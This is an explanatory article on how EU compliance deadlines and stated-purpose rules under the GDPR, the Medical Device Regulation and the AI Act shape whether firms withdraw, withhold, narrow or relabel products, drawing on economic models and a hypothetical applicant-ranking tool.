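# How compliance deadlines change which AI systems are built, withdrawn or relabelled

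## How start dates and stated purposes decide which products a law covers

A compliance deadline is the day a law's duties begin to bind the firms and people it covers. In the European Union, that day often falls years after legislators adopt the text, to give firms time to prepare. Some EU laws cover a product only if its maker presents it as intended for a particular use, such as diagnosing a disease or ranking job applicants. A firm that expects heavy duties can comply, stop selling in Europe, never launch there, start selling its product before the deadline, or describe the product as something else.

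Industry groups, researchers and regulators disagree about how often firms do any of this. For AI, the answer depends on the EU's AI Act of 2024, which uses both a date and a stated purpose to decide which products it covers. Its heaviest duties have yet to start. Two older laws have a longer record. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) of 2016 governs the handling of personal data. The Medical Device Regulation (MDR), formally *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017), sets safety rules for medical products from bandages to diagnostic software.

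### One product, four legal events

An EU regulation becomes law when it enters into force, usually twenty days after publication. Most of its duties apply only from a later date, called the application date, and a long law can have several. The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, its first bans applied from 2 February 2025, and its last high-risk duties will apply from 2 August 2028.

The date that usually matters for a product is the day its maker placed it on the market. Article 3 of the AI Act defines this as first making a system or model available on the EU market. The supply can be free or paid, but it must be in the course of a commercial activity. A firm that builds a system for its own use never places it on the market, so the Act has a parallel term, "putting into service". The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026)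 reproduces the Act with the latest changes marked. The MDR's definitions of both terms are nearly identical.

A law's transitional provisions determine what happens to products already on sale when the law starts to apply.

An imaginary firm sells a program for ranking job applicants. The European Commission's public overview of the law, *AI Act*, lists CV-sorting software as a standard example of a high-risk use. The firm didn't have to do anything about its program when the Act entered into force in August 2024. In March 2027 it makes its first EU sale, to a Belgian retailer, which places the program on the market. The duties for hiring tools begin to apply on 2 December 2027. They include a risk management system, logging, data quality checks, human oversight, a conformity assessment before sale and an entry in an EU database.

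None of these duties apply to the firm's ranker, because a transitional provision exempts high-risk systems that were on the market before the duties began. The firm can keep selling the program to new private customers in 2028 and 2029, as long as it makes no significant change to the design. If it then adds automatic scoring of video interviews, it will very probably lose the exemption and have to meet all the duties. A competitor that launches an identical program in January 2028, ten months after the firm, has to comply before its first sale.

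### What "intended purpose" means

Whether the ranker counts as a hiring tool depends on its intended purpose, which Article 3(12) of the AI Act defines as the use the provider intends, including the specific context and conditions of use. The provider is the firm that develops the system, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name. The evidence of that intent is what the firm writes in its instructions for use, promotional or sales materials and statements, and technical documentation.

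Article 2(12) of the MDR works the same way but uses slightly different documents: the label, the instructions, the promotional or sales materials and statements, and the clinical evaluation, which is the maker's file of medical evidence. Both lists include advertising, so claims made on a sales page count even if the manual claims less.

Neither definition depends on what customers do with the product. The AI Act covers that separately as "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour. A provider of a high-risk system has to plan for such misuse, but the intended purpose generally determines whether the system is high-risk.

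Under the MDR, the stated purpose is part of what makes something a medical device. The term covers any instrument, software or other article that its manufacturer intends for a medical purpose such as diagnosis, monitoring, prediction or treatment of disease. According to the European Union's introductory remarks to the MDR, general-purpose software is not a device even when a hospital uses it, and neither is software for lifestyle and well-being. A spreadsheet used on a cancer ward is therefore not a medical device. If two phone apps read the same pulse signal, but one developer offers to detect a heart rhythm disorder and the other offers help with relaxation, the first app can be a medical device and the second not.

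EU product law lets a manufacturer's stated purpose decide whether a product is regulated, mainly because the law checks most risky products before they go on sale, when there is no commercial use to inspect. The assessor judges the product against the stated purpose instead. The MDR defines a device's performance as its ability to achieve the purpose its manufacturer states, and weighs benefit against risk for that same purpose. Without a stated use, the assessor could not tell whether a device is accurate enough. An error of half a degree may be tolerable in a thermometer for checking whether an adult has a fever but dangerous in one for premature babies.

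A maker can answer for its claims and its design because it controls them, but it has much less control over what a buyer does later. Authorities also could not classify every product themselves. The European Commission's non-binding *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe classification as the provider's own responsibility, with national market surveillance authorities supervising.

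The weakness of this arrangement is that providers and deployers (the organisations that use a system) have a reason to seek a lower risk class, because duties rise with the class, as Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026) point out in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*. The law limits how far a maker can lower the class by rewording a system's stated purpose. The Commission's draft would disregard an exclusion in the terms of service if the marketing contradicts it.

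### How the AI Act sorts systems and models

Article 6 of the AI Act contains two routes to high-risk status, each tied to an annex.

Annex I of the AI Act lists existing EU product laws, including those for medical devices, toys and lifts. An AI system is high-risk by this route if it is a product covered by one of those laws, or a safety component of such a product, and that law requires a third party to assess the product before sale. Under the Medical Device Regulation (MDR), the third party is a notified body, an independent organisation authorised to certify products against EU rules. AI software that needs a notified body's certificate under the MDR is therefore also high-risk under the AI Act. An app that its maker presents as a wellness product falls outside both the MDR and the Annex I route.

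The Digital Omnibus on AI, the European Union's amending law of July 2026 (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2026), tied the "safety component" test more closely to the provider's stated purpose. A component now performs a safety function if its intended purpose, as the provider determines it, is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. AI that serves only convenience, user assistance or performance tuning does not qualify. However, a component whose failure would endanger health and safety counts regardless of how the provider describes it. The Omnibus also moved machinery to a part of Annex I where the AI Act's high-risk requirements do not apply directly. Equivalent requirements are due under the machinery rules by 2 August 2028.

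Annex III lists uses directly, in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential public and private services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and the administration of justice and democratic processes. Each area contains specific use cases, and the AI Act Service Desk's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), a Commission help page, stresses that a system has to match one of them, not just operate in the area. For example, software that scores exams is high-risk, but software that only draws up the school timetable is not. Under certain conditions, a provider may also conclude that a system on the list poses no significant risk, but it must document and register that conclusion.

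Most other systems face few duties or none. Chatbots must disclose that they are machines, and systems that generate images, audio, video or text must mark their output. The Service Desk repeats an estimate, made when the law was first proposed, that about 85% of AI systems would face no requirements.

The Act has a separate chapter for general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. Under the Act, a model becomes a system only when someone adds further parts, such as a user interface. The European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, describes the Act as regulating systems by their risks and models by their capabilities. A developer cannot take a broadly capable model out of this chapter by stating a narrow purpose for it, such as writing poetry. The chapter's duties have applied since 2 August 2025 to models new to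 the market, with extra duties for models that pose "systemic risk".

A chatbot built on such a model counts as a system, so Article 6 and the chatbot's intended purpose determine whether it is high-risk. If an employer sets up a general chatbot that was not high-risk to rank job applicants, the employer changes its intended purpose and takes on the provider's duties.

### Products already on sale

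The three laws treat existing products differently. The GDPR gives them no lasting exemption. Organisations had two years from its entry into force to bring existing data processing into line, and from 25 May 2018 the same rules applied to a ten-year-old website and a new one.

The EU Medical Device Regulation (MDR) gives "legacy" devices extra time to comply. A device that was lawfully on sale under the older directives may stay on sale until a final date, provided its manufacturer makes no significant change to its design or intended purpose. After that date, the manufacturer must have it certified under the new rules or stop selling it.

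The AI Act treats older high-risk systems more leniently than older general-purpose models. Under Article 111(2), a high-risk system that was on the market before the cut-off falls under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems used by private customers have no final compliance date, so an unchanged product could in principle stay on sale indefinitely. Providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design stays the same. (The Service Desk's help page gives 31 December 2030, but the article gives 2 August, both before and after the amendment.) The Act's bans apply to both old and new systems. General-purpose models from before August 2025 get only a delay. *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, lists 2 August 2027 as the date by which they must meet the same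 duties as newer models.

The Omnibus postponed the duties for high-risk systems and also changed the cut-off date for exempting systems already on the market. The 2024 text set the cut-off at 2 August 2026 for every high-risk system, even though the duties for Annex I products were to start a year later. An Annex I product that came to market during that year could have been sold legally without meeting the new requirements, but would have become subject to all of them in August 2027. The amended article instead sets the cut-off at the date on which the high-risk chapter applies. That chapter now has separate dates for the two annexes, and the natural reading is that each system follows the date for its own annex. If so, companies have sixteen more months to bring Annex III systems to market under the exemption, and two more years for Annex I systems.

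The other change settles what must be on the market in time. EU product law normally applies this test to each individual unit, which makes little sense for software. According to the preamble to the Omnibus, if a provider lawfully supplied a single copy before the date, later copies of the same type and model are also exempt and need no further certification. A firm with a nearly finished product therefore has a reason to make one early sale and then keep the design unchanged.

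It is less clear how much a legacy system can change later without losing its exemption. Article 111(2) of the 2024 Act refers to "significant changes" in design, while the preamble in one place refers to a design that "remains unchanged". The article's wording is binding, and it leaves room for bug fixes and small updates. It is also unsettled whether advertising a new use would end the exemption if the code stayed the same. The MDR's legacy rule expressly mentions intended purpose, whereas Article 111(2) mentions only design. The Act's preamble equates a significant change with a "substantial modification", which includes a change to the purpose for which the system was assessed, but a legacy system may never have had such an assessment.

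### The dates side by side

The table gives the main dates for the three laws. Legislators have postponed the start of the MDR and of the AI Act's high-risk duties, the latter largely because technical standards were late. The GDPR began to apply on the date set in its original text.

| Law | Event | Original date | Date after amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Entry into force | 24 May 2016 | No change |
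| GDPR | Application | 25 May 2018 | No change |
| MDR | Entry into force | 25 May 2017 | No change |
| MDR | Application | 26 May 2020 | 26 May 2021 |
| MDR | End of extra time for most legacy devices | May 2024 | 31 December 2027 or 31 December 2028, by risk class |
| AI Act | Entry into force | 1 August 2024 | No change |
| AI Act | First eight prohibited practices | 2 February 2025 | No change |
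| AI Act | Ban on AI for non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
| AI Act | General-purpose models, new to the market | 2 August 2025 | No change |
| AI Act | General-purpose models on the market before 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2027 | No change |
| AI Act | General application date | 2 August 2026 | No change |
| AI Act | Marking of AI-generated content, for systems on the market before 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
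| AI Act | High-risk systems, Annex III (listed uses) | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act | High-risk systems, Annex I (regulated products) | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| AI Act | Cut-off for the exemption of existing high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 | The start of the duties for the annex concerned |
| AI Act | Existing high-risk systems meant for public authorities | 2 August 2030 | No change |

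The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the Annex III duties would have begun. Firms that had been preparing for August 2026 could not be sure of the later date until that summer, so their actions in the first half of the year need to be interpreted with that uncertainty in mind.

### Four ways to respond

A firm that does not want to meet a law's duties for a product has four main options. The imaginary applicant ranker can illustrate all four.

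- Withdrawal is removing from a market a product that was on sale there. The firm ends its European contracts and keeps selling the ranker in the United States.
- Withholding is not launching in one market a product that is launched elsewhere. The firm brings out its next version in the United States and Canada and leaves out the EU.
- Narrowing is reducing the stated purpose while leaving the product largely as it was. The manual now describes a tool for checking that applications are complete, though the ranking function is still there.
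- Relabelling is describing the product as belonging to a less regulated category. The firm sells the same program as a general-purpose document assistant.

"Withdrawal" also has a technical meaning in the AI Act, where it covers any measure to stop a system in the supply chain from being made available, including one that an authority orders. Debates about deadlines concern the commercial decision to leave. There is no sharp line between narrowing and relabelling, but both differ from a real redesign. Deleting the ranking function removes the risk that concerned the legislators, whereas if the firm edits only the manual, employers may keep ranking people as before.

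Some of these responses are easier to observe than others. When a product is withdrawn, its listing disappears. Withholding can be detected only by comparing markets, and a late launch may have other causes, such as translation or a small sales team. Detecting narrowing or relabelling requires comparing old and new versions of the developer's documents, but if the developer described the product cautiously from the start, there is no earlier version to compare.

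The design of each law also limits how companies can respond to it. The GDPR has a start date but no intended-purpose trigger. It restricts the purposes for which an organisation may use personal data, but it applies to the processing of those data whatever the maker says the product is for, so relabelling a product does not avoid the law. A foreign company that wants to avoid the GDPR has to stop serving people in the EU or stop handling their data. The GDPR can therefore provide evidence about withdrawal and withholding around a fixed date, but very little about narrowing or relabelling. The MDR and the AI Act's high-risk rules have both a date and a purpose trigger, so companies can respond to them in all four ways.

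## The case that dated rules drive products off the market

Critics of EU technology law mostly warn that companies will withdraw or withhold products. They reason that a new law raises a product's costs and may lower its income, so some products stop being worth selling. A fixed start date concentrates many of those decisions around one day. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) sets out the argument in a model of developers who offer apps in Google's Play Store.

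### Why old products leave on the date and new ones stop sooner

Before building an app, a developer estimates the revenue it will earn. In the model, this estimate is r = ρ + ε, where ρ is the revenue the app would actually earn and ε is a random error. Building the app costs C0, which the developer can't recover if the app fails. The developer builds the app if r is larger than C0.

The law raises the cost of developing an app from C0 to C1, because the developer now has to pay for things like legal advice and a data protection officer. It also lowers the app's expected revenue from r to r − Δ, for example because the developer can no longer target advertising at users who refuse consent. An app is now worth building only if r − Δ is larger than C1, so the law stops apps for which r lies between C0 and C1 + Δ.

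The developer of an app already in the store has paid to build it and knows what it earns, so the developer only has to compare the reduced revenue, ρ − Δ, over the rest of the app's life with the cost of making it comply. Until the law applies, the app brings in its full revenue and needs no changes, so the developer gains nothing by withdrawing it early. Janßen and colleagues therefore expect apps with low sales to leave when the law starts to apply, but not before.

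A new app earns revenue for years after launch, and some of those years may fall after a new law begins to apply. Launches can therefore drop as soon as developers know the law is coming. But they may find out late. Web searches and developer-forum posts about the GDPR did not peak until the quarter when it began to apply, two years after legislators passed it.

### A worked example

Suppose an app earns €6,000 a year and would earn €4,500 a year under the law, ignoring running costs and interest. When the law starts to apply, the app has two years left before it is obsolete, and making its old code comply would cost €10,000. The developer would spend €10,000 to earn €9,000, so the developer withdraws it. Before that date, the app earned €500 a month with no compliance cost, so there was no reason to withdraw it earlier.

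Suppose a new app has the same yearly income and lasts three years. It costs €15,000 to build and another €4,000 to make compliant, which is less than reworking old code would cost. Without the law it would make a profit of €3,000. If the developer launches it one year before the application date, it earns €6,000 in the first year and €4,500 in each of the next two, and loses €4,000 overall.

| Decision | Income still to come | Costs still to pay | Outcome |
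|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the old app, no law | €12,000 | None | It stays |
| Keep the old app once the law applies | €9,000 | €10,000 | It leaves |
| Launch the new app, no law | €18,000 | €15,000 | It launches |
| Launch the new app one year before the date | €15,000 | €19,000 | It never appears |

The developer could also launch the new app and withdraw it on the application date instead of complying. That pays only if the launch comes more than two and a half years before the date, because the app needs that long to earn back its €15,000. Developers had about 25 months' notice of the GDPR, so with these figures, no such app would have been worth launching once they knew about the law.

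The result for the old app depends heavily on the compliance cost. The app would have stayed on the market if compliance had cost €4,000 instead of €10,000. The model also leaves out a third choice, carrying on without complying and hoping that no authority notices.

The example follows the GDPR, but the AI Act exempts existing high-risk systems with private customers, which reverses part of the prediction. If the invented law had the same exemption, a new app launched a year early would keep its full €18,000 and avoid the compliance cost, so the developer would launch it. An identical app launched on the application date would earn €13,500 against costs of €19,000. For the AI Act, the model therefore implies a rush of launches before the date and a drop afterwards, with few withdrawals on the date. Withdrawals would come later, one at a time, when an old system needs a redesign large enough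 to end its exemption.

### Why products with small sales go first

Much of the cost of compliance is fixed. A risk management file takes about as much work for a product with fifty customers as for one with fifty thousand. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) gathers estimates that complying with the AI Act could cost as much as €400,000 for some systems, or add up to 17% to development costs. A cost of €400,000 would be 80% of a year's sales for a product that brings in €500,000 annually, and 0.8% for one that brings in €50 million.

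The same problem affects products with low sales at large firms. Azamatov, Sadenova and Boldyryev (2026), in *The European Medical Device Ecosystem*, note that compliance costs for medical devices rise with the number of product families a firm sells, not with its revenue. A large manufacturer can afford to certify a rarely used children's catheter but may decide that the sales don't justify the cost.

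The evidence that compliance costs fall more heavily on small firms is stronger than the evidence that they are large overall. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reviews GDPR research and treats the heavier cost to small firms as the robust finding. One study it reviews estimated that total production costs rose by only 0.1% to 0.6%.

Evidence from the United States is cleaner, because the regulator there relaxed the approval rules for some established types of medical device and not for others. Rogers (2023), in *Regulating the Innovators*, compared the two groups and found that innovation and the entry of new firms both rose where the rules were relaxed. The gains in innovation were largest among smaller firms and those with less regulatory experience. However, Rogers studied the effect of relaxing rules, and introducing new ones on a fixed date may not have an equal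 and opposite effect.

### Why lost launches can cost more than lost products

A mass withdrawal is easy to see but may do little harm, because developers already know how well their existing apps sell and drop the ones that few people use. The apps that disappeared around the start of the GDPR had a combined market share of about 3.3%, according to the NBER's *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations* (2022), a summary of the app study.

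Developers can't be sure before launch which apps will succeed. Suppose they would normally launch 1,000 apps a year, of which 20 become very popular, and a law halves the number of launches. If developers could predict success perfectly, they would cancel only apps that were going to fail, and users would still get all 20. If success were pure chance, users would get about 10.

Janßen and colleagues test whether developers could predict which apps would succeed. They compare the percentage fall in the number of new apps with the percentage fall in the total use of apps launched in that period. If the two are equal, developers had no idea which apps would succeed. If use fell much less, the missing apps were mostly ones that few people would have wanted. In their data, the number of successful new apps fell nearly as much as the number of new apps.

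In the Technology Policy Institute's podcast interview *Joel Waldfogel on Privacy and Innovation* (2022), Waldfogel, one of the four economists, says he considers the wave of exits unimportant despite its size, but the fall in new launches potentially a huge loss that is hard to see.

The loss falls mainly on users. If success is pure chance, developers keep entering until the average app just covers its costs, so average profits are zero with or without the law. How much users lose depends on whether a missing app had close substitutes. The argument is probably weaker for specialised software that a firm builds with particular hospitals or employers in mind, since the firm can better predict its sales.

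### When willing firms cannot get a certificate

A developer who is willing to pay for GDPR compliance can go ahead without anyone's approval. Under the MDR, the makers of most devices above the lowest risk class also need a certificate from a notified body. If the certificate does not arrive in time, they have to stop selling the device, however profitable it is.

If 10,000 products need certificates within four years and notified bodies can assess a total of 2,000 a year, 2,000 products will miss the deadline even if every manufacturer applies on the first day. If every manufacturer waits until the last two years, 6,000 will miss it.

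Team-NB, the European association of medical device notified bodies, described a similar problem in *New MDR Transition Timelines and Notified Body Capacity* (2023). It had expected more applications in 2023 and 2024 than its members could process, so that certificates would expire and products would leave the market. The expected peak was worse because many manufacturers had renewed their old certificates a few years earlier, and those renewals were due to expire on the same day, 26 May 2024.

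Legislators accepted the argument and extended the deadline. According to the preamble to the European Union's *Regulation 2023/607* (2023), many devices would very likely have missed the deadline without an extension, creating a risk of shortages.

Manufacturers as well as notified bodies caused the queue. Team-NB complained that applications were late and incomplete, and that capacity stood idle while manufacturers put off applying. Its members, the notified bodies, have an interest in blaming applicants, but the legislators also found that many manufacturers, especially smaller ones, were not ready. Late applications from other firms could still delay a firm that applied early.

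A long wait for a certificate can also lead a firm to withdraw a product, even if the certificate would eventually come. Suppose the old app in the example needed a certificate, and complying cost only €4,000. With €9,000 still to earn, the developer would pay. But if the certificate came fourteen months after the deadline, only ten months of sales would remain. Those would bring in €3,750, less than the cost of complying, so the developer would withdraw the app. Azamatov and colleagues report that queues under the MDR have led some manufacturers to withdraw devices with lower profit margins.

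Waiting uses up patent protection for new devices, because protection runs from the day the inventor files. In a calibrated economic model from 2026, which Azamatov and colleagues review, three extra years of protection for devices in the highest risk class would raise development effort aimed at the EU by about 13.5% if the EU were the only market, and by 5.6% in a version with two markets. Nobody has yet observed an effect of that size.

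The AI Act could also produce a queue. In November 2025, Euronews (2025) quoted Hanane Taidi, head of the certifiers' association TIC Council, as saying that many member states had missed the deadline for naming their AI authorities. No certifier can become a notified body under the Act until those authorities exist.

The Digital Omnibus temporarily lets notified bodies that already work under laws such as the MDR assess high-risk AI in products covered by those laws, on certain conditions, for 18 months from 27 July 2026. That period ends in January 2028, about six months before the duties for Annex I products begin. A notified body not designated under the AI Act by then could not help firms that apply late. Most Annex III systems would avoid any queue for notified bodies, because the Act lets their providers carry out the conformity assessment themselves.

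### When the date is known but the terms are not

Uncertainty about a law can hold back a product even if the law later turns out to be mild. Pindyck's *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (1990) starts from the premise that firms can delay most investments but cannot get their money back once they have made them. Waiting is valuable if better information is coming. Pindyck therefore advised governments that want more investment to consider whether their policies are stable and credible.

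In *Wait-and-See*, Stokey (2013) studied a case that resembles a compliance deadline. A firm knows the date of a tax reform but not the new rate. It receives a steady flow of projects that only it can carry out, such as sites for new plants, and it decides once how much to spend on each. Stokey proved that any uncertainty about the rate makes the firm stop investing for some time before the date, and that the pause is short if the uncertainty is small.

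In her numerical example, a tax rate of 20% will change in six months to either 22% or 42%, with nearly equal chances. The firm invests nothing during those six months, then carries out most or all of its delayed projects in a burst once it knows the rate. If it had known the new rate from the start, it would have begun adjusting its investment immediately, even if that rate was 42%.

Providers of high-risk AI were in a similar position before the Omnibus, with a deadline but without the technical standards meant to show them how to comply. A briefing by the European Parliament's research service, EPRS (2026), lists missing standards, guidance and compliance tools among the problems raised in the Commission's consultations. *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* (2026) cites several studies and surveys that link this kind of uncertainty to hesitation over investment, though hesitation reported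 in a survey is weaker evidence than a count of cancelled products.

Stokey's model, in which firms are only waiting for clarity, predicts that launches will rebound once the terms are known, while the app model, in which compliance costs are the problem, predicts that launches will stay low. Both are compatible with a dip before the deadline, so a study has to follow launches for some time afterwards to distinguish between them.

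Stokey's result also assumes that the project will still be available later. If a rival could take it immediately, firms would race to be first rather than wait. That limits the argument in crowded AI markets, although going first also has disadvantages. Stern's *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017) found that the first firms in a new category of medical device in the US spent 34% (7.2 months) longer in the approval process than those that followed. Technological novelty explained little of the gap. *Counting the Costs and Opportunities of Medical Tech Regulation*, a Smith School of Business article on Stern's research, reports that the share of financially constrained firms was also 25% to 52% lower among pioneers than among followers. If the first applicant has to find out what the regulator wants, even a firm with rivals may prefer to be second.

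### Who makes the case and what they want changed

Large companies have been among the AI Act's most visible critics. *Sovereign Large Language Models* (2025) describes an open letter in which more than 160 executives, from firms including Siemens, Renault and Airbus, warned of high compliance costs and disproportionate liability. Amazon's chief technology officer, Werner Vogels, compared the Act's likely effects to those of the GDPR, which he considers too complicated, and called for a more balanced approach. If the fixed-cost argument is right, however, companies of this size are the most able to stay in the market.

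Team-NB wants regulators to approve new notified bodies faster and to stop changing the MDR guidance so often, which already runs to more than 80 documents and 1,500 pages. It also wants manufacturers to send complete applications on time. It does not ask for weaker safety requirements. The Commission has since set maximum times for each stage of a device assessment, which will bind notified bodies from 25 February 2027. Azamatov and colleagues point out that these limits do not add capacity.

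In November 2025, the European Commission proposed tying the start of the AI Act's high-risk duties to the availability of standards or other support tools. This would have directly addressed the problem of firms knowing the deadline but not what compliance will require. Legislators set new fixed dates instead. They did respond to the fixed-cost argument by letting all small and medium-sized firms use a simplified quality management system that the 2024 text had reserved for the very smallest. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* favours going further and applying the heaviest duties only to the largest organisations, as India's data protection law allows.

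In the podcast interview, Waldfogel says that the app study shows a downside of the GDPR, but that this does not make it a bad law. He wants its supporters to state how large they think the benefits are and to be honest about which ones they have evidence for.

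## The case that firms change the stated purpose instead

In the model of app developers, a firm facing a new law has two main options, which are to pay to comply or to stop selling. Under the AI Act and the MDR, a firm can also reword its product's stated purpose. If the new wording frees the product from the more demanding rules, and costs less than complying or losing the market, the firm has no reason to leave the market.

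### The price of a new description

Suppose the maker of the applicant ranker expects €500,000 in profit from European customers over the product's remaining life. Complying with the AI Act would cost €400,000 and leave €100,000, while withdrawing from Europe would leave nothing. The firm could instead spend €20,000 rewriting its manual, sales pages and contracts so that they no longer mention ranking people. It would lose a fifth of the original profit because some customers wanted that function, but it would still keep €380,000.

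A market surveillance authority may reject the new description. The firm would then have to comply and might also have to pay a fine. For most breaches of a provider's duties, the maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, and for small and medium-sized firms it is the lower of the two. The EU's Digital Omnibus extended this lower ceiling to somewhat larger firms, called small mid-caps. With a turnover of €5 million, the firm risks a fine of at most €150,000 on top of the €400,000. Complying from the start would be better only if the firm thought the chance of intervention was above about 51%.

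If compliance cost €600,000, the product would not be worth keeping under its old description. A firm would then withdraw it only if it could not change the description. On this view, withdrawals come mainly from firms whose products, like pacemakers, cannot be sold as something else, such as wellness gadgets.

The case for rewording depends on losing few sales. If customers buy the product for its ranking, not mentioning it could cost the firm four-fifths of its profit instead of one-fifth, leaving €80,000. Complying would then be more profitable than rewording, even if rewording carried no risk of a fine. Rewording should therefore appeal most to makers of products with several uses, and to makers whose customers already know what the product can do.

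### Car makers that added weight

Koichiro Ito and James Sallee measured a similar response among Japanese car makers in *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation* (2018). Japan set fuel-economy targets that fell in steps as a car's weight rose. Suppose cars under 1,000 kg must travel 18 km on a litre of petrol and all others only 16 km. A 990 kg car that travels 17 km fails. If its maker adds 10 kg of equipment, the car passes, although it burns slightly more fuel.

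Without such steps, the weights of different models should spread out fairly smoothly. Ito and Sallee looked for clusters of cars at the weights where an easier target began, a method economists call bunching analysis. Their data cover cars sold in Japan from 2001 to 2013. When the government moved the steps during that period, the clusters moved too, which buyers' tastes can't easily explain. They estimated that the rule had made about 10% of vehicles heavier, by about 110 kg on average. The extra weight worked against the fuel savings the policy was meant to achieve, and heavier cars are also more dangerous to people in other cars.

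These makers altered a physical product to reach an easier category, whereas a software firm may only have to pay for new text, which supports the argument about stated purposes. But an authority can dispute what a program is for in a way that it can't dispute a car's measured weight. The study also can't show that firms reword before they withdraw, since Japanese car makers were very unlikely to leave their home market. And because the 10% is a share of all vehicles, including many that were too far from a step to be worth changing, it isn't a forecast for software.

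### Three ways around the AI Act

*Red Teaming AI Policy*, by Rui-Jie Yew, Bill Marino and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, classifies the ways a firm might reduce its duties under the Act. They use the term "avoision" for conduct on the line between lawful avoidance and unlawful evasion. To qualify, a practice must follow the letter of the law, go against its intent and make economic sense for the firm. Their taxonomy has three tiers: staying outside the law's scope, using an exemption, and falling into a category with lighter duties.

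A firm could argue that it falls outside the Act's scope. The Act covers foreign providers if their system's output is used in the EU. A provider could run its system abroad and give the results to an employee there, who then makes a decision about someone in Europe. The firm would argue that only the human decision crossed the border. That argument may fail because the Act's preamble extends the law to output *intended* for use in the EU, expressly to prevent circumvention.

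A firm could also use the Act's exemption for scientific research. The exemption covers AI that a firm develops and puts into service solely for scientific research and development, and the text does not clearly exclude commercial research. A firm could organise product development as research and later use the datasets in commercial products. Yew and her co-authors cite the precedent of Japan, which killed about 330 whales a year under a scientific exemption in international whaling rules.

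In their example of a lighter category, a company with an AI product for schools could present it as a general-purpose model that happens to be useful in teaching, because such models carry lighter duties than high-risk systems. The same tier includes narrowing the stated purpose. A customer who changes a system's purpose can take over the provider's duties, so the provider has a reason not to anticipate other uses.

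Most of these behaviours are hypotheses. Yew and her co-authors say that little such conduct had been documented under the AI Act when they wrote in 2025, and they rely instead on precedents from other fields, often from outside the EU. These precedents show that some firms have done comparable things under other laws, but not how common the conduct will be under the AI Act or whether a European authority would tolerate it. They also concede that no court had yet interpreted the Act, and that some of the strategies might prove implausible.

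The schools example already looks doubtful, because a finished school product counts as a system and the lighter chapter on models does not apply to it. A broad description may even put the product in the high-risk class, as the hiring example below shows.

### The applicant ranker as a document search tool

The European Commission's draft guidance on high-risk classification, published on 19 May 2026, is the most detailed guide to how authorities may treat a system's new description. According to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026), the consultation ran until 23 July, and the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year. The Commission's website still lists it as a draft. Even the final version will not bind the courts, though national authorities will probably follow it.

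If the applicant ranker is sold openly as one, it is easy to classify as high-risk, since Annex III covers software that filters applications or evaluates candidates. The European Commission's examples of high-risk systems include a tool that compares CVs with a job description and lists the top five candidates.

Recruiters in that example can override the list, but in the Commission's view this has no effect on whether the system falls under Annex III, because human involvement cannot change what a system is for. Human oversight is one of the duties attached to high-risk systems, so a provider can't use it as a reason to be exempt from them.

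Now the firm keeps the program but renames it a "document search tool for HR teams". A recruiter pastes in a job description, and the program lists the applications with the closest matches first. The tool still serves recruitment, so the firm has to rely on Article 6(3). This exempts a system on the Annex III list if the provider intends it for one of four limited jobs:

- a narrow procedural task, such as detecting duplicate files
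- improving the result of work that a person has already finished, such as polishing a text
- detecting patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
- a preparatory task for a later assessment

If the system meets one of these conditions, the provider does not also have to show that the remaining risk is small. The exemption for preparatory tasks seems to fit the system's new name closely, because the Act's preamble lists searching and indexing as examples.

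The Commission reads the exemptions narrowly, however. A task counts as preparatory only if its output is general background for the decision, not an evaluation of the individual case or a recommended outcome. Scoring or ranking inputs is not a narrow procedural task either. A system that lists applicants in order of fit evaluates each of them, even if the list is labelled as something else.

The rule on profiling is even harder to avoid by rewording a system's stated purpose. A system on the Annex III list that profiles people is always high-risk, even if it would otherwise qualify for an exemption. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as performance at work, interests or reliability. A program that reads a CV to estimate how well the applicant suits a job is therefore profiling. The rule also applies to profiling of people other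 than applicants. In another of the Commission's examples, a tool that checks whether recruiters depart from past hiring patterns loses the exemption because it evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics.

The firm could change the program instead of the name. If it removes the matching, and the software only organises the contents of CVs in a database that recruiters can search, the Commission would exempt it. (The draft calls this a narrow procedural task but cites the provision on preparatory tasks, so the legal ground needs tidying up.)

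The distinction between exempt and high-risk tools is a fine one. The Commission also describes a sourcing tool that takes a recruiter's criteria, such as technical skills and years of experience, searches CV databases and professional websites, and returns a shortlist. It considers this tool high-risk, with no exemption available. But a recruiter who searches the exempt database for Java programmers with five years' experience also gets a list of names. The difference seems to be whether the recruiter or the program does the selecting. Many products do some of both, so a firm that wants a lighter classification has plenty of room to argue for one.

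A firm might also argue that its tool is not AI. The Act does not cover simple traditional software, and *Red Teaming AI Policy* describes how a firm could exploit this by wrapping AI in ordinary code. In the hiring case, an AI model could read each CV once and attach tags such as "strong leader", which recruiters would then search by keyword. The search involves no AI. The argument is still weak because the judgement about each applicant comes from the model, though no court has ruled on such a design.

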